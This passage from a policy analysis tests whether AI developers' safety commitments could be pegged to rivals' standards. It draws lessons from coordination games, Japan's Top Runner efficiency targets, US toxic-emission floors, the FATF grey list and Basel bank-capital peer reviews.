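| 7 | $1.30 | $0.90 | $0.10 | −$1.10 |
| 5 | $1.10 | $1.10 | $0.70 | −$0.10 |
| 3 | $0.50 | $0.90 | $0.90 | $0.50 |
| 1 | −$0.50 | $0.30 | $0.70 | $0.70 |

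Within five or ten rounds, with three minor exceptions, everyone in a group was choosing the median effort from the group's first round. First-round medians varied considerably, and groups that started with a low median stayed there, although every player would have earned the most if everyone had chosen 7. In the large minimum games, by contrast, effort fell towards 1 wherever a group began.

If nine players are at 7 and one drops to 1, the other eight go from earning $1.30 each to $0.10 in the minimum game. In the median game they still earn $1.30, and the player who dropped loses 50 cents. The median's stability also makes it hard for a mediocre group to improve. When everyone is at 4, each earns $1.00, and a player who moves to 5 alone gets 95 cents and leaves the median at 4. Five of the nine would have to move together to raise it.

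The median game used smaller groups than the minimum game, which had 14 to 16 players, but group size does not seem to explain the contrast. In one version of the median game, each subject played in a group of 9 and a group of 27 at the same time, and the results did not differ significantly.

This suggests that pegging developers' commitments to the median would preserve whatever standard was typical when the commitments began. But the comparison fails for developers below the median, who may gain customers or time by being there. In the game, a player at 2 in a group whose median is 6 earns 40 cents instead of the $1.20 he would earn at 6, so he has good reason to catch up.

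### Japan's Top Runner programme

Japan has pegged a legal duty to the leader since 1999. Its Top Runner programme sets energy-efficiency targets for products such as cars, refrigerators and televisions. The government's brochure, *Top Runner Program* (2015), lists 31 types of product, up from 11 at the start.

For each type, officials work with the industry to measure every model on the market and find the most efficient. They set a target at that model's efficiency plus the improvement they expect from new technology, and give manufacturers three to ten years to reach it. A company has to meet the target on average across the units it sells, so it can still sell some less efficient models. If the target for a refrigerator is 300 kilowatt-hours a year, a company that sells 60% of its refrigerators at 280 and 40% at 330 has met it.

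Officials anchor the target to the best product only after leaving out custom-made goods, goods that a company sells at a loss to improve its image, and goods that rely on rare or unproven technology. They also set separate targets by size, because a target taken from a 15-inch television would drive 21-inch ones off the market.

Japanese officials based earlier targets on what manufacturers told them was possible, and according to the brochure, this approach could save less energy than expected. Basing a target on a product already on sale leaves less to argue about. The process usually takes about a year and a half from proposal to law.

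After the deadline, the government collects each company's sales and efficiency figures. If a company is far below the target, the minister can issue a recommendation, then publish it, then order the company to comply. A company that defies the order faces penalties, according to *Energy Efficiency Standards for Japanese Appliances*. The IEA's *Top Runner Programme* (2024) notes that the duty extends to importers, so foreign companies selling in Japan cannot avoid it. Small producers are exempt, however, and the government acts only against companies that are financially strong enough to cope. Such exemptions make sense for electricity use, where the total matters, but if a risk depends on the weakest link, they could leave out the company that determines it.

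Officials expected efficiency to improve by 35% over five to ten years across 13 groups of products, and it improved by 48%, according to government figures reported by bigEE. The 2015 brochure claims that every category beat expectations, although three of the 26 results in its table appear to fall short. Neither set of figures shows how much efficiency would have improved without the programme, and a target that manufacturers beat by more than a third may have been too easy. APEC's *Household Appliances in Japan and the Philippines* makes the related criticisms that the best product on sale may be a poor guide to what is technically and economically feasible, and that the programme encourages small improvements over inventive ones.

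### Toxic emissions in the United States

The Clean Air Act uses a similar anchor for toxic pollution from factories, boilers and incinerators. Congress adopted it in 1990 because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had struggled to set health-based limits when it was unclear which pollutants were dangerous, according to a 2018 ruling on FindLaw. Anyone regulating AI developers would have much the same difficulty. It is easier to observe what the most careful companies do than to calculate how much care is enough.

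Judge Pillard (2018) explains the rule in *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency*. EPA sorts plants into categories and sets a limit for each pollutant. An existing plant may emit no more than the best-performing 12% of plants in its category emit on average, and a new plant must match the best similar plant. Lawyers call this limit a "floor", which is confusing because it caps emissions and is based on the cleanest plants. EPA then considers whether to require deeper cuts, and weighs the cost only at this stage. The D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court that hears most of these cases, wrote that plants must generally be "at least as clean as their peers". The limits are legally binding on every large plant, so a plant that lags behind cannot opt out.

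In a category with fewer than 30 plants, EPA (2015) averages the best five instead. With only six developers, the "best performers" would be everyone except the worst, and their scores of 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 average 7. Three developers would have to rise to 7, and a newcomer would have to start at 9.

The rule depends on measurements that EPA often doesn't have. In *National Association of Clean Water Agencies v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Sentelle (2013) reviewed EPA's limits for the country's 204 sewage sludge incinerators, set under a nearly identical section of the act. EPA had surveyed only nine municipalities, choosing those whose equipment it expected to perform best. For one type of incinerator, the best 12% meant 18 units, and for some pollutants EPA had data on as few as five. The court allowed EPA to estimate, but sent parts of the incinerator regulation back because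 the agency had not shown that its estimates were reasonable.

Emissions vary even at the cleanest plant, so EPA adds an allowance. It sets the limit at a level it is 99% confident the best plants will meet in their next tests. The less data there is, the larger the allowance. Suppose the best plant averages 10 over three test runs with a standard deviation of 3, while the top 12% average 15 over 36 runs with a standard deviation of 5. The usual formula gives a limit of about 27 for new plants, based on the best plant, and about 22 for existing ones, based on the top 12%. New plants therefore get the looser limit, even though it is based on a cleaner plant. NACAA (2012), an association of state and local air regulators, complained that this had happened in most of EPA's proposed categories of boiler.

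Some earlier limits were looser still. For several industries, EPA identified the equipment that the best plants used and then set the limit at the worst result any plant had obtained with it. The court rejected this because factors other than equipment also affect emissions. For medical waste incinerators, EPA relied on the limits in state regulations and assumed that plants were meeting them. The rule was meant to copy the best performers, but in one case those limits averaged 5,227 parts per million, while incinerators with no controls averaged 2,770. A regulator who relied on safety frameworks could be misled in the same way, since two companies can promise the same safeguard and get very different protection from it.

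Critics also objected to EPA's use of carbon monoxide as a substitute measurement for organic pollutants. Many of these pollutants are hard to measure, so EPA limits carbon monoxide, which tends to fall along with them. The data supported a limit of 6 parts per million for one type of new coal boiler, but EPA raised every carbon monoxide limit below 130 to 130 because its figures appeared to show no benefit from going lower. The court ruled that EPA had not justified raising the limits. That ruling came in 2018, 18 years after Congress had wanted standards in place for every category.

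### Comparing the anchors

Measurement error is a reason to peg a commitment to the median. Suppose six developers all stop 90% of attacks, but each developer's test score has a random error of about 3 percentage points. On average, the highest score will be about 94%, the lowest about 86% and the median 90%. A duty pegged to the leader would require more than any company achieves, while a clause pegged to the floor would let companies stop fewer attacks than any of them does now. Averaging several top performers, as the EPA does, reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

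Higher anchors require a developer to know more about its rivals. A developer needs evidence about only one careless rival to drop to the floor, about three of its five rivals to drop to the median, and about all five to drop to the leader's level. This is an advantage in a clause that lets a developer lower its standard, provided that it keeps the standard high when the evidence is missing. But it weakens a duty to raise the standard, because a developer can say it doesn't know what the leader does.

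All three anchors can be gamed. If a commitment is pegged to the floor, a company that wants to relax it only has to find one reckless release. If it is pegged to the leader, one exaggerated claim can raise the standard for everyone. The median is the hardest to manipulate, because one such claim can move it no further than the next developer's standard. Companies can also game the categories used to set standards. Under Japan's fuel-economy targets for 2010, a petrol car weighing 1,015 kilograms had to travel 17.9 kilometres per litre, but one weighing 1,016 had to travel only 16.0. For 2015, Japan replaced nine weight bands with 16, but one extra kilogram could still lower the target by 1.8 kilometres per litre. An AI developer whose model was just above a capability threshold would have a similar reason to get it classed just below.

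Pegging the commitment to the leader demands the most effort from followers. In the model, a duty pegged to the median raises the lowest standard from 2 to 7 for 8 units of extra effort, while pegging it to the leader raises that standard to 9 but takes another 9 units. Much of that added effort falls on the developers that may find care most burdensome, and they would have the strongest reasons to cheat, lobby for exemptions or move elsewhere.

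Pegging a commitment to the leader may also discourage the leader. If every company must adopt each improvement, the one that made it loses its advantage once the others catch up. The United Nations' *top runner program* describes the opposite effect in Japan, where companies compete to make the most efficient product and so raise the next target. The outcome probably depends on how long the leader can profit from being ahead. If an improvement costs $20 million and brings in $5 million a year until rivals match it, the leader needs more than four years to make a profit, so it would be deterred by a three-year deadline but not by a ten-year one. Safety work that customers never notice may bring in nothing, in which case no deadline is long enough. Because there are so few frontier developers, they could also agree not to use a costly safeguard so that none of them has to adopt it.

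The highest rival is therefore the safest anchor for a company that insists on a downward clause, though the median is still much better than the floor. For a duty, the median seems better because it is harder to distort and burdens followers less. It would need scheduled increases, like the expected progress that Japan adds to its targets, because otherwise the group could stay at its starting level, as the players in the median games did.

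### When no company leads in everything

So far each developer's standard has been a single number. In practice a company may have the best security and mediocre testing. Suppose three developers score as follows:

| | Security | Testing | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Developer B | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Developer C | 6 | 6 | 9 |

C has the highest total. If A and B may each fall to C's level, A can cut its security from 9 to 6, and B can do the same with its testing. The loss is greater if each developer may drop to its best rival's score on each safeguard separately, because C can then also cut its monitoring from 9 to 6, and the group could lose all three of its best practices.

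A duty to match the best score on each safeguard has the opposite problem, because it demands a score of 9 on three safeguards when no company has a 9 on more than one. EPA also chooses the best plant separately for each pollutant, so a new plant may have to match several plants at once. Some safeguards may also conflict. Giving outside evaluators deeper access to a model can improve testing, but it means more people could leak the weights.

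The median of the three developers is 6 for every safeguard. A duty to reach it would require A to raise testing by two units and B to raise security and monitoring by one unit each. C already meets it on all three safeguards. Anthropic's general upleveling clause could be read in any of these ways.

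## Did the FATF grey list raise the weakest jurisdictions?

Japan's efficiency targets and America's emission limits bind companies because a government can punish those that miss them. Countries have no government above them, so pressure on the weakest has to come from elsewhere. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, has tried to put that pressure on countries with weak controls on money laundering. It writes the international standards against laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. It can't fine a country or make a parliament pass a law, but it can publish the names of countries with serious gaps. Bankers call its main list the grey list.

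### How far laundering is a weakest-link problem

Money laundering makes the proceeds of crime look legitimate, usually by passing them through accounts and companies that hide the owner. The launderer chooses the route, much as an attacker chooses which AI model to use. If nine countries make their banks identify customers and a tenth does not, the launderer can open an account in the tenth and send the money from there to the nine.

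Money laundering only partly resembles a weakest-link problem. A small country's banks can't absorb billions of dollars without somebody noticing, so lax rules do more damage in a country with a large financial sector. Terrorists need much less money, so the size of the sector is a poor guide to how useful a country is to them. The harm from laundering also adds up, because each laundered million rewards some crime even if the rest is stopped.

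Other countries can protect themselves too, like Brooks's islander with his own dyke. Suppose banks in a strict country stop 30% of the dirty transfers that start there, and banks in a lax country stop 5%. If the strict country's banks accept every transfer from the lax country, a launderer succeeds 95% of the time by going through the lax country and 70% of the time by starting in the strict one. If the strict country's banks check those incoming transfers more closely and stop 40% of the dirty ones, going through the lax country works only 57% of the time, which is worse for him than starting in the strict one.

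A list of lax countries shows banks where to look harder, so it can reduce the harm from a lax country before that country changes anything.

### From evaluation to listing

FATF (2024) sets out the procedure, which begins with a mutual evaluation. Officials from other countries visit and judge both whether the country's laws meet FATF's 40 recommendations and whether its system achieves 11 practical outcomes, such as confiscating criminals' money. FATF's members then discuss the report and adopt it. They refer the country for closer review if it has any of these:

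- poor ratings on 15 or more of the 40 recommendations
- poor ratings on three or more of six core recommendations, which cover matters such as identifying customers and reporting suspicious transactions
- low or moderate effectiveness on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, with at least two of them low
- low effectiveness on at least six of the 11 outcomes

None of these thresholds depends on how other countries did, so they don't fall if every country does worse, unlike a commitment pegged to the weakest, median or best performer. FATF also reviews any country that takes no part in the system or won't let it publish the evaluation promptly, so a country can't avoid review by staying away.

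A country that FATF refers usually gets a 12-month observation period to fix the main problems. If it has not largely done so, reviewers from other countries consult its government and draw up an action plan with deadlines. FATF asks for a high-level political commitment to the plan, then publicly names the country as a "jurisdiction under increased monitoring", the grey list's official title. In Iraq's latest case, about 19 months passed between the adoption of its evaluation and its listing.

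To come off the list, a country has to complete its plan and then host a team of at least five people. The team normally spends two days meeting a minister, officials and private companies to confirm that the reforms are in place and that the government intends to keep them.

A country that refuses to commit, or makes too little progress, can end up on a separate black list. FATF may ask its members to require their banks to make extra checks on business with that country and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures such as closing local branches of that country's banks. Three countries were on the black list after FATF's October 2026 meeting, according to the National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). FATF called for countermeasures against North Korea and Iran, and for extra checks on Myanmar.

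Iran is the clearest failure. It has left most of its action plan undone since 2016, according to *International cooperation* (2026) by Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA. Both Iran and North Korea were already under heavy sanctions, so a listing threatened them with little further loss.

### The criteria of October 2024

Poor countries used to dominate the grey list. In February 2025 more than half of the listed countries were in Sub-Saharan Africa, according to the Basel Institute on Governance (2025). FATF had changed its criteria four months earlier, for the round of evaluations then beginning. A country that meets a referral threshold now gets priority for active review if it also meets one of three conditions:

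- it is a member of FATF
- the World Bank classes it as high-income, unless it has two banks or fewer
- its financial sector is worth more than $10 billion, measured by broad money (roughly, cash plus bank deposits)

The size condition serves the same purpose as the capability threshold for AI models. FATF can still review a smaller country if its members see a particular danger.

The least developed countries, as the United Nations defines them, get further relief. FATF (2024) announced that it would not give them priority unless it agreed that they posed a significant risk. Under its procedures, however, those above $10 billion go into active review unless the review group agrees that they do *not* pose a significant risk. The two versions give different results when the group can't agree. Under either version, least developed countries can have two years of observation instead of one.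 FATF thought the reforms could halve the number of low-capacity countries it listed in the new round.

FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions in June. On 30 October, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco and added none. That left 18: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen.

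Only four of the 18 jurisdictions are in Sub-Saharan Africa, probably because many African countries completed their plans. The new criteria are a less likely explanation because they have had little time to take effect.

### Why a list without penalties can hurt

FATF tells its members to take its findings about grey-listed countries into account. It does not require extra checks or ask anyone to punish those countries. According to the National Law Review, American banks have no duty to run extra checks on every customer connected to a listed country.

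In *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), the political scientist Julia Morse explains why governments fear the list. Banks use it when they rate the risk of doing business in a country, and may then ask for more documents, delay payments, charge more or close accounts. Local banks and companies bear the cost and press their government to do what FATF wants. Private firms therefore do most of the enforcing, although FATF has no authority over them and doesn't pay them. Morse finds that listed countries brought their laws against terrorist financing up to FATF's standard faster than other countries did.

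Banks have a selfish reason to take the list seriously, because their regulators can punish them for handling dirty money. In 2012, HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion to settle American charges over money laundering and sanctions. A bank that had ignored a published warning would struggle to defend itself if it were caught handling dirty money.

The best-known estimate of the cost of grey-listing comes from Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*. They studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Because many other things affect foreign investment, they used machine learning to choose which economic variables to control for. They estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP, or $3.8 billion a year for a $50 billion economy.

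That figure seems too high to take at face value. For a country that normally receives inflows worth 10% of its GDP, it would mean losing three quarters of them. FATF also does not list countries at random. A government that neglects its financial laws may be failing in other ways that put investors off, and no method can control for failings that nobody has measured.

Other studies find smaller effects. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used records from SWIFT, the network that carries banks' payment messages. After a listing, the number of payments a country received from abroad fell by up to 10%, while the number it sent did not change. *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows* (Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, 2017) found no general stigma effect on international bank flows.

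These results don't necessarily contradict one another, since the number of payments can hold steady while a few large investments disappear. But they make it hard to say that listing reliably does great economic damage. The threat of listing may prompt reform even if it doesn't. A finance minister who has read the IMF paper has good reason to act during the observation period, and studies of the effects of listing miss countries that reform in time to stay off the list.

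### Côte d'Ivoire, 2024 to 2026

FATF listed Côte d'Ivoire on 25 October 2024 because of weaknesses in how it detected and stopped illicit transactions. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) reports that the government then agreed to a plan covering supervision, investigations, information sharing and enforcement. It also reports that the government supervised banks more closely, made it easier to find out who owns a company and cooperated more with foreign investigators, while the police made more use of financial intelligence and the authorities opened more investigations and prosecutions for laundering and terrorist financing.

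On 19 June 2026, just under 20 months after the listing, FATF decided that Côte d'Ivoire had substantially completed the plan. A team visited, and FATF removed the country from the list at its next meeting.

The order of events fits Morse's account, and some of the reforms changed official practice as well as the law. The evidence that banks and investors forced the change is weaker. In March 2025, five months after the listing, Côte d'Ivoire still sold $1.75 billion of bonds to foreign investors. Its government may have acted to avoid expected costs, or because it wanted better financial policing anyway. The case also can't show whether the reforms will last, or how much less dirty money now passes through Abidjan.

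Exits like Côte d'Ivoire's are common. By 2024, FATF had publicly listed more than 100 countries, and more than 80 of them had completed their reforms and left the list.

### Laws without results

Parliaments can pass a law faster than police and judges can learn to use it, and many countries have passed laws that they don't yet use effectively. FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% ten years earlier, but that most had much poorer results in practice. The gap between law and practice is widest in the poorest countries. FATF's president said in October 2026 that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries had rated low for effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. That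 averages about nine of the 11 outcomes per country, and six low ratings are enough for a referral.

Iraq left FATF's monitoring in 2018 but returned to the grey list in June 2026, so an exit isn't always permanent. Shafaq News' *Global financial watchdog returns Iraq to financial crime list* reports that the new plan includes adding some missing rules, such as a legal framework for companies that deal in virtual assets. But much of the plan concerns practice, including more reports of suspicious transactions from risky sectors and more investigations and prosecutions.

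FATF accepts much of this criticism. Its president told ACAMS, an association of compliance professionals, that its follow-up used to concentrate on laws and will now cover effectiveness too. FATF (2022) has also cut the evaluation cycle to six years, and gives countries three years after an evaluation to deal with their deficiencies. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that members agreed in October 2026 to tailor assessments for low-capacity countries so that those countries can begin with the most important reforms.

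These changes should help, but results are harder to inspect than laws. A two-day visit can establish that a financial intelligence unit exists and has staff, but is much less likely to reveal whether a well-connected launderer would get caught. The number of prosecutions is also an imperfect measure, because a government can raise it by charging minor offenders.

### When banks leave altogether

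A bank that considers a country risky can check each customer there more carefully or stop doing business there, which is often cheaper. If a larger bank earns $20,000 a year from a small foreign bank's account and the extra checks cost $30,000, it will close the account even if it believes the customer is honest. Poor countries lose the most because their banks bring in little revenue and often depend on a few larger banks abroad for access to dollars.

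*On the Global Retreat of Correspondent Banks* (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020) found that the number of correspondent banking relationships worldwide fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. Banks withdrew more from countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit finance. This is what one would expect if the grey list contributed, but the list can't explain the whole decline because banks were also cutting costs and responding to fines.

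FATF says it never asked banks to withdraw. It tells them not to cut off whole classes of customers, and to keep aid, remittances and legitimate charity work flowing. But the list gets its force from that withdrawal. If every bank followed the advice perfectly, a listing would do little harm to honest businesses, and they would have less reason to lobby their governments. Withdrawal can also defeat the list's purpose, because people who lose their bank accounts turn to cash and informal transfers, which are harder to monitor.

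European Union law requires banks to make extra checks on business with countries that the European Commission lists as high-risk. The Commission generally adds countries on FATF's lists to its own. The Commission's list covers only countries outside the Union, so Bulgaria, a member, could spend three years on FATF's grey list without appearing on it.

### Lenience toward the powerful

The countries with the largest financial sectors also help run FATF, which needs its members' consensus to list a country publicly. A country with enough allies among the members can therefore delay a listing. RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024) quotes its analyst Tom Keatinge, who saw the new criteria as an attempt to fit evaluations to each country's risk. He wanted FATF to add higher standards for the financial centres that still help illicit money move.

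A field experiment supports him. In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to company-formation firms in over 180 countries, asking them to set up a company whose owner nobody could trace. Nearly half of the replies included no request for proper identification. Firms in the small tax havens that rich countries had long pressed to reform followed the rules more often than firms in the rich countries did.

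That is perhaps the best evidence that outside pressure can change practice as well as law, although the havens had faced several campaigns besides FATF's. It also suggests that the weakest jurisdictions were not under the most pressure.

In 2016, for example, FATF's evaluators rated the United States non-compliant on the transparency of company ownership. The country later began requiring companies to report their owners, but the Treasury ended that requirement for American companies in August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). FATF's members can order a new rating when a country's compliance with one of the six core recommendations worsens. Company ownership is not among the six, so they can only ask the country to deal with the problem. FATF adopted a new evaluation of the United States in October and plans to publish it in December.

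FATF membership does not fully protect a country from being grey-listed. FATF listed Türkiye from 2021 to 2024 and South Africa from 2023 to 2025, though both were members. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023, and AMLP Forum reports that the suspension continues, although Russia is on neither the grey list nor the black list. The revised criteria also prioritize the review of every member that meets a referral threshold.

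Even an impartial FATF would have trouble disciplining the largest economies, because it relies on market pressure. A bank can stop clearing payments for a small country and lose little business, but no international bank can do without dollars.

### Which of these conditions AI has

FATF could raise standards without legal power because it published a standard that applied to every country, inspectors from other countries checked compliance, and banks made a bad assessment expensive. Countries generally improved their laws, but the results in practice were mixed, and FATF had little success with countries that were already isolated or too important to shut out.

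AI has no common standard, since each developer writes its own framework. The European code of practice comes closest, but it has no agreed threshold below which a developer goes on a list.

Outsiders have begun inspecting AI developers, but mostly by invitation, as with METR's work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. FATF reviews even countries that do not participate, whereas nobody can inspect the inside of a closed developer without its consent. Outsiders can test open-weight models without permission, so the developers with the poorest safeguards on released models may be among the easiest to identify.

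The third condition is mostly unmet in AI. Cloud companies, insurers, investors and business customers could all penalize careless developers, using the safety grades that outside groups already publish. Banks act on FATF's list partly because they face large fines themselves, but a cloud company that rents chips to a careless developer runs no comparable risk, and a customer may prefer a model that refuses fewer requests.

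Withdrawal would also protect people less in AI than in banking. Banks that stop taking transfers from a lax country receive less dirty money, but customers who stop using a careless developer's models can still be harmed by them.

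## Did the Basel rules hold when bank regulators watched each other?

Banks take FATF's grey list seriously partly because they fear their own regulators. Those regulators also need each other to be strict, but they have little to threaten one another with. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres, agrees minimum rules for large international banks. The most important rules concern capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders do. When a large bank fails, the damage spreads to banks abroad that have lent to or traded with it. But strict rules make a country's own banks lose business. Suppose a bank funds each $100 it lends with $8 of capital, on which shareholders expect 10%, and $92 of borrowing at 4%. Raising the capital to $10 and cutting the borrowing to $90 adds 12 cents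 a year to the cost of the loan, so a foreign bank under looser rules can undercut it. The Committee's minimum has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own rules.

Each thinly capitalised bank adds its own danger to the financial system, and a giant bank adds far more than a small one, so financial stability depends on something closer to a sum weighted by size than to a pure weakest link. A strict country also keeps much of the benefit of its strictness, because its own taxpayers and businesses usually suffer most when its banks fail. Bank regulators therefore have more reason than AI developers to be careful even when others are not.

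### Inspecting each other's rules

In 2012 the Basel Committee set up the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme to check whether members adopt what they have agreed. One part tracks timing through members' own progress reports, which the Committee turned into a half-yearly colour-coded table, according to its *Basel III Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013). The other part is a peer review of members' rules.

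The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) describes how a review works. The country first assesses itself. A team of experts from other members then compares its rules with the Basel standards line by line and uses data from a sample of banks to estimate how much each deviation matters. The sample normally covers at least 60% of the relevant banking assets. The country can comment on the draft but is not supposed to negotiate the findings. A second team reviews the draft before the Committee approves and publishes it.

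The Committee approves reports by consensus, but if members still disagree, the minority's views go into a footnote. A single objector therefore seems unable to block a bad grade, whereas FATF needs consensus to put a country on its list.

| Grade | Effect of the deviations on financial stability or fair competition |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant (until 2025, "materially non-compliant") | Significant |
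| Non-compliant | Severe, or the country has not adopted the standard |

The grading is close to a weakest-link rule. A country's overall grade should normally be no more than one notch above its lowest component grade, and extra strictness in one area can't make up for a gap in another.

Countries can improve their grade by changing their rules during the review, up to a cut-off date about three months before publication. They can also ask for more time, usually no more than three months. Each report lists these changes, and the published grade describes the rules after they were made. As with FATF's observation period, some of the pressure on countries takes effect before the result is public.

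Countries also changed their rules after being assessed. By December 2014, many had brought theirs closer to the Basel standards, according to the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014). PwC's *Basel Committee publishes follow-up reports on Basel III implementation assessments* notes that the Committee later published what members had done or planned by the end of 2017 about the deviations it had found. This is reasonable evidence that peer review can change written rules. It is weak evidence about practice, because the reviewers don't check whether banks follow the rules or how well supervisors enforce them.

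### Europe's poor grade

The first big embarrassment came in 2012, when a preliminary review found the European Union's draft rules materially non-compliant in two respects. Fox Business' *Basel slams EU implementation of bank capital rules* called the report unusually blunt and said it had upset officials in Brussels.

The final report, published in December 2014, covered the nine EU countries then on the Committee. Of the 14 components, eight were compliant and four largely compliant. One was materially non-compliant, mainly because of how the EU treated lending to companies and governments when banks used their own models of credit risk. The last was non-compliant because the EU exempted certain derivatives from a capital charge that covers losses when the other party's credit weakens. The overall grade was materially non-compliant, one notch above the grade of the worst component.

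The United States got a report the same day. The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States* rated two of 13 components materially non-compliant and none worse. Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* noted that the EU was the only jurisdiction reviewed by then to get a poor overall grade.

It was also home to 14 of the 30 banks that regulators considered most important to the world's financial system, compared with eight in the United States, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why Europe should comply with new banking rules* (2014). So the members with the largest share of these banks had the worst grade, and the Committee could not fine them or make them change. The rating agency Fitch said fixing all the major faults would require changes to EU law (The Global Treasurer's *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance,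 says Fitch* (2014)).

The EU later adopted most of the Committee's final package. The European Commission says in *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* (June 2026) that it has fully applied everything except the trading rules since 1 January 2025. That is the Commission's own assessment, and the Committee had only begun to review members' adoption of the package by December 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025).

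### The last package slips

That package completes Basel III, the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis. It limits how far banks can use their own models to reduce the capital they need. One part, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, sets the capital banks must hold against losses from trading bonds, shares, derivatives and other assets. Banks can calculate this requirement with a standard formula or, if regulators approve, with their own models, which usually give a lower figure.

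American regulators proposed their version in July 2023, under Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. It would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 20%. Banks fought it and got Republicans and dozens of Democrats in Congress to press the Fed to reconsider, Asharq Al-Awsat reported in October 2026. Some Fed governors also opposed it, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026). It had not become law when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and Barr gave up the supervision post early that year.

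His successor, Michelle Bowman, led a new proposal in March 2026. It formally withdrew the first one and would reduce the largest banks' capital requirements by up to 4.8%, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* (2026). A group of banks that must now hold $100 billion would have needed about $120 billion under the first plan and about $95 billion under the second. The new proposal also set no date for banks to comply (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026).

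Britain delayed the rules while it waited to see what the Americans would do. In September 2024 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, moved its start date back six months to January 2026. On 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office, it moved the date again, to January 2027. The Bank of England said this would allow time for American plans for the package to become clearer. The PRA had also considered competitiveness and growth, according to its statement in Global Trade Review's *UK regulator delays implementation of Basel 3.1*. Earlier that month PRA head Sam Woods had said Britain should avoid a "race to the bottom" (Zawya's *BoE delays Basel bank capital rules by one year*).

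In July 2025 the PRA delayed the rules on banks' own trading models until January 2028, again to see what other jurisdictions would do. In June 2026 it proposed loosening some of them, for example by giving banks three years of monitoring instead of one before a test of their models could affect their capital. Woods said the extra time had let the PRA take account of how others were applying the rules (Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA sets out adjustments to its market risk internal model approach*).

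In 2024 the European Commission postponed the trading rules by a year, to January 2026, saying it wanted to keep in step with other major jurisdictions and preserve a level playing field. In June 2025 it postponed them by another year. The financial services commissioner, Maria Luís Albuquerque, called hesitation elsewhere worrying but said the EU would not take part in a race, according to EUbusiness.

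The Commission could not postpone the rules again after that second delay, so in June 2026 it let them start on schedule in January 2027 but added three years of relief, including a multiplier that reduces the extra capital. AFME, a lobby group for banks in Europe's financial markets, welcomed a measure that "effectively offsets" the increases until 2029. Officials wanted to see what the United States and Britain would do, according to Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards*. The European Parliament and national governments had up to six months to object.

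The table shows where the rules stood at the start of December 2026.

| Rules | Earlier start date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| EU, trading | January 2025 | Due January 2027, with relief until the end of 2029 |
| EU, rest of the package | January 2025 | In force |
| Britain, banks' own trading models | Mid-2025 | Due January 2028 |
| Britain, rest of the package | Mid-2025 | Due January 2027 |
| United States | First proposal withdrawn | No final rules |

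On 1 December Bowman told Congress that she expected the Fed to finalise its rules that month, according to Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*.

### How far did standards fall?

The EU applied most of the package and gave way only on trading, even though the United States had no final rules and Britain was still waiting. Standards therefore did not all fall to the lowest level, whereas in the six-developer model with no margin, one careless rival was enough to lower everyone's.

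Even in trading, the EU's relief only cancels an increase in capital requirements, leaving them no lower than before. Only the American proposal would cut large banks' requirements below their current level. American banks would not necessarily hold less capital than European ones, because the two start from different levels and the 2023 plan went beyond the international minimum. Critics of that plan called the extra requirements gold-plating. Stricter requirements comply with the Basel rules, but the minimum gave opponents in Washington an argument against going higher.

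Britain delayed the package but shortened its transition period so that the rules would still apply in full from January 2030, as MNI's *BOE* (2025) reported. If that date holds, the delay reduces safety only by leaving British banks with lower capital for a few years.

The EU's delay looks less temporary. Its relief lasts until five years after the original start date, and the Commission has also planned permanent changes to the trading rules so that EU banks can compete with US banks on equal terms (Wilkes (2026), in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*). The Commission is still working on these changes, and banks are asking it to treat diversified trading more generously (Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*). The delay gave the Commission time to learn what its rivals would do and banks time to ask for weaker rules.

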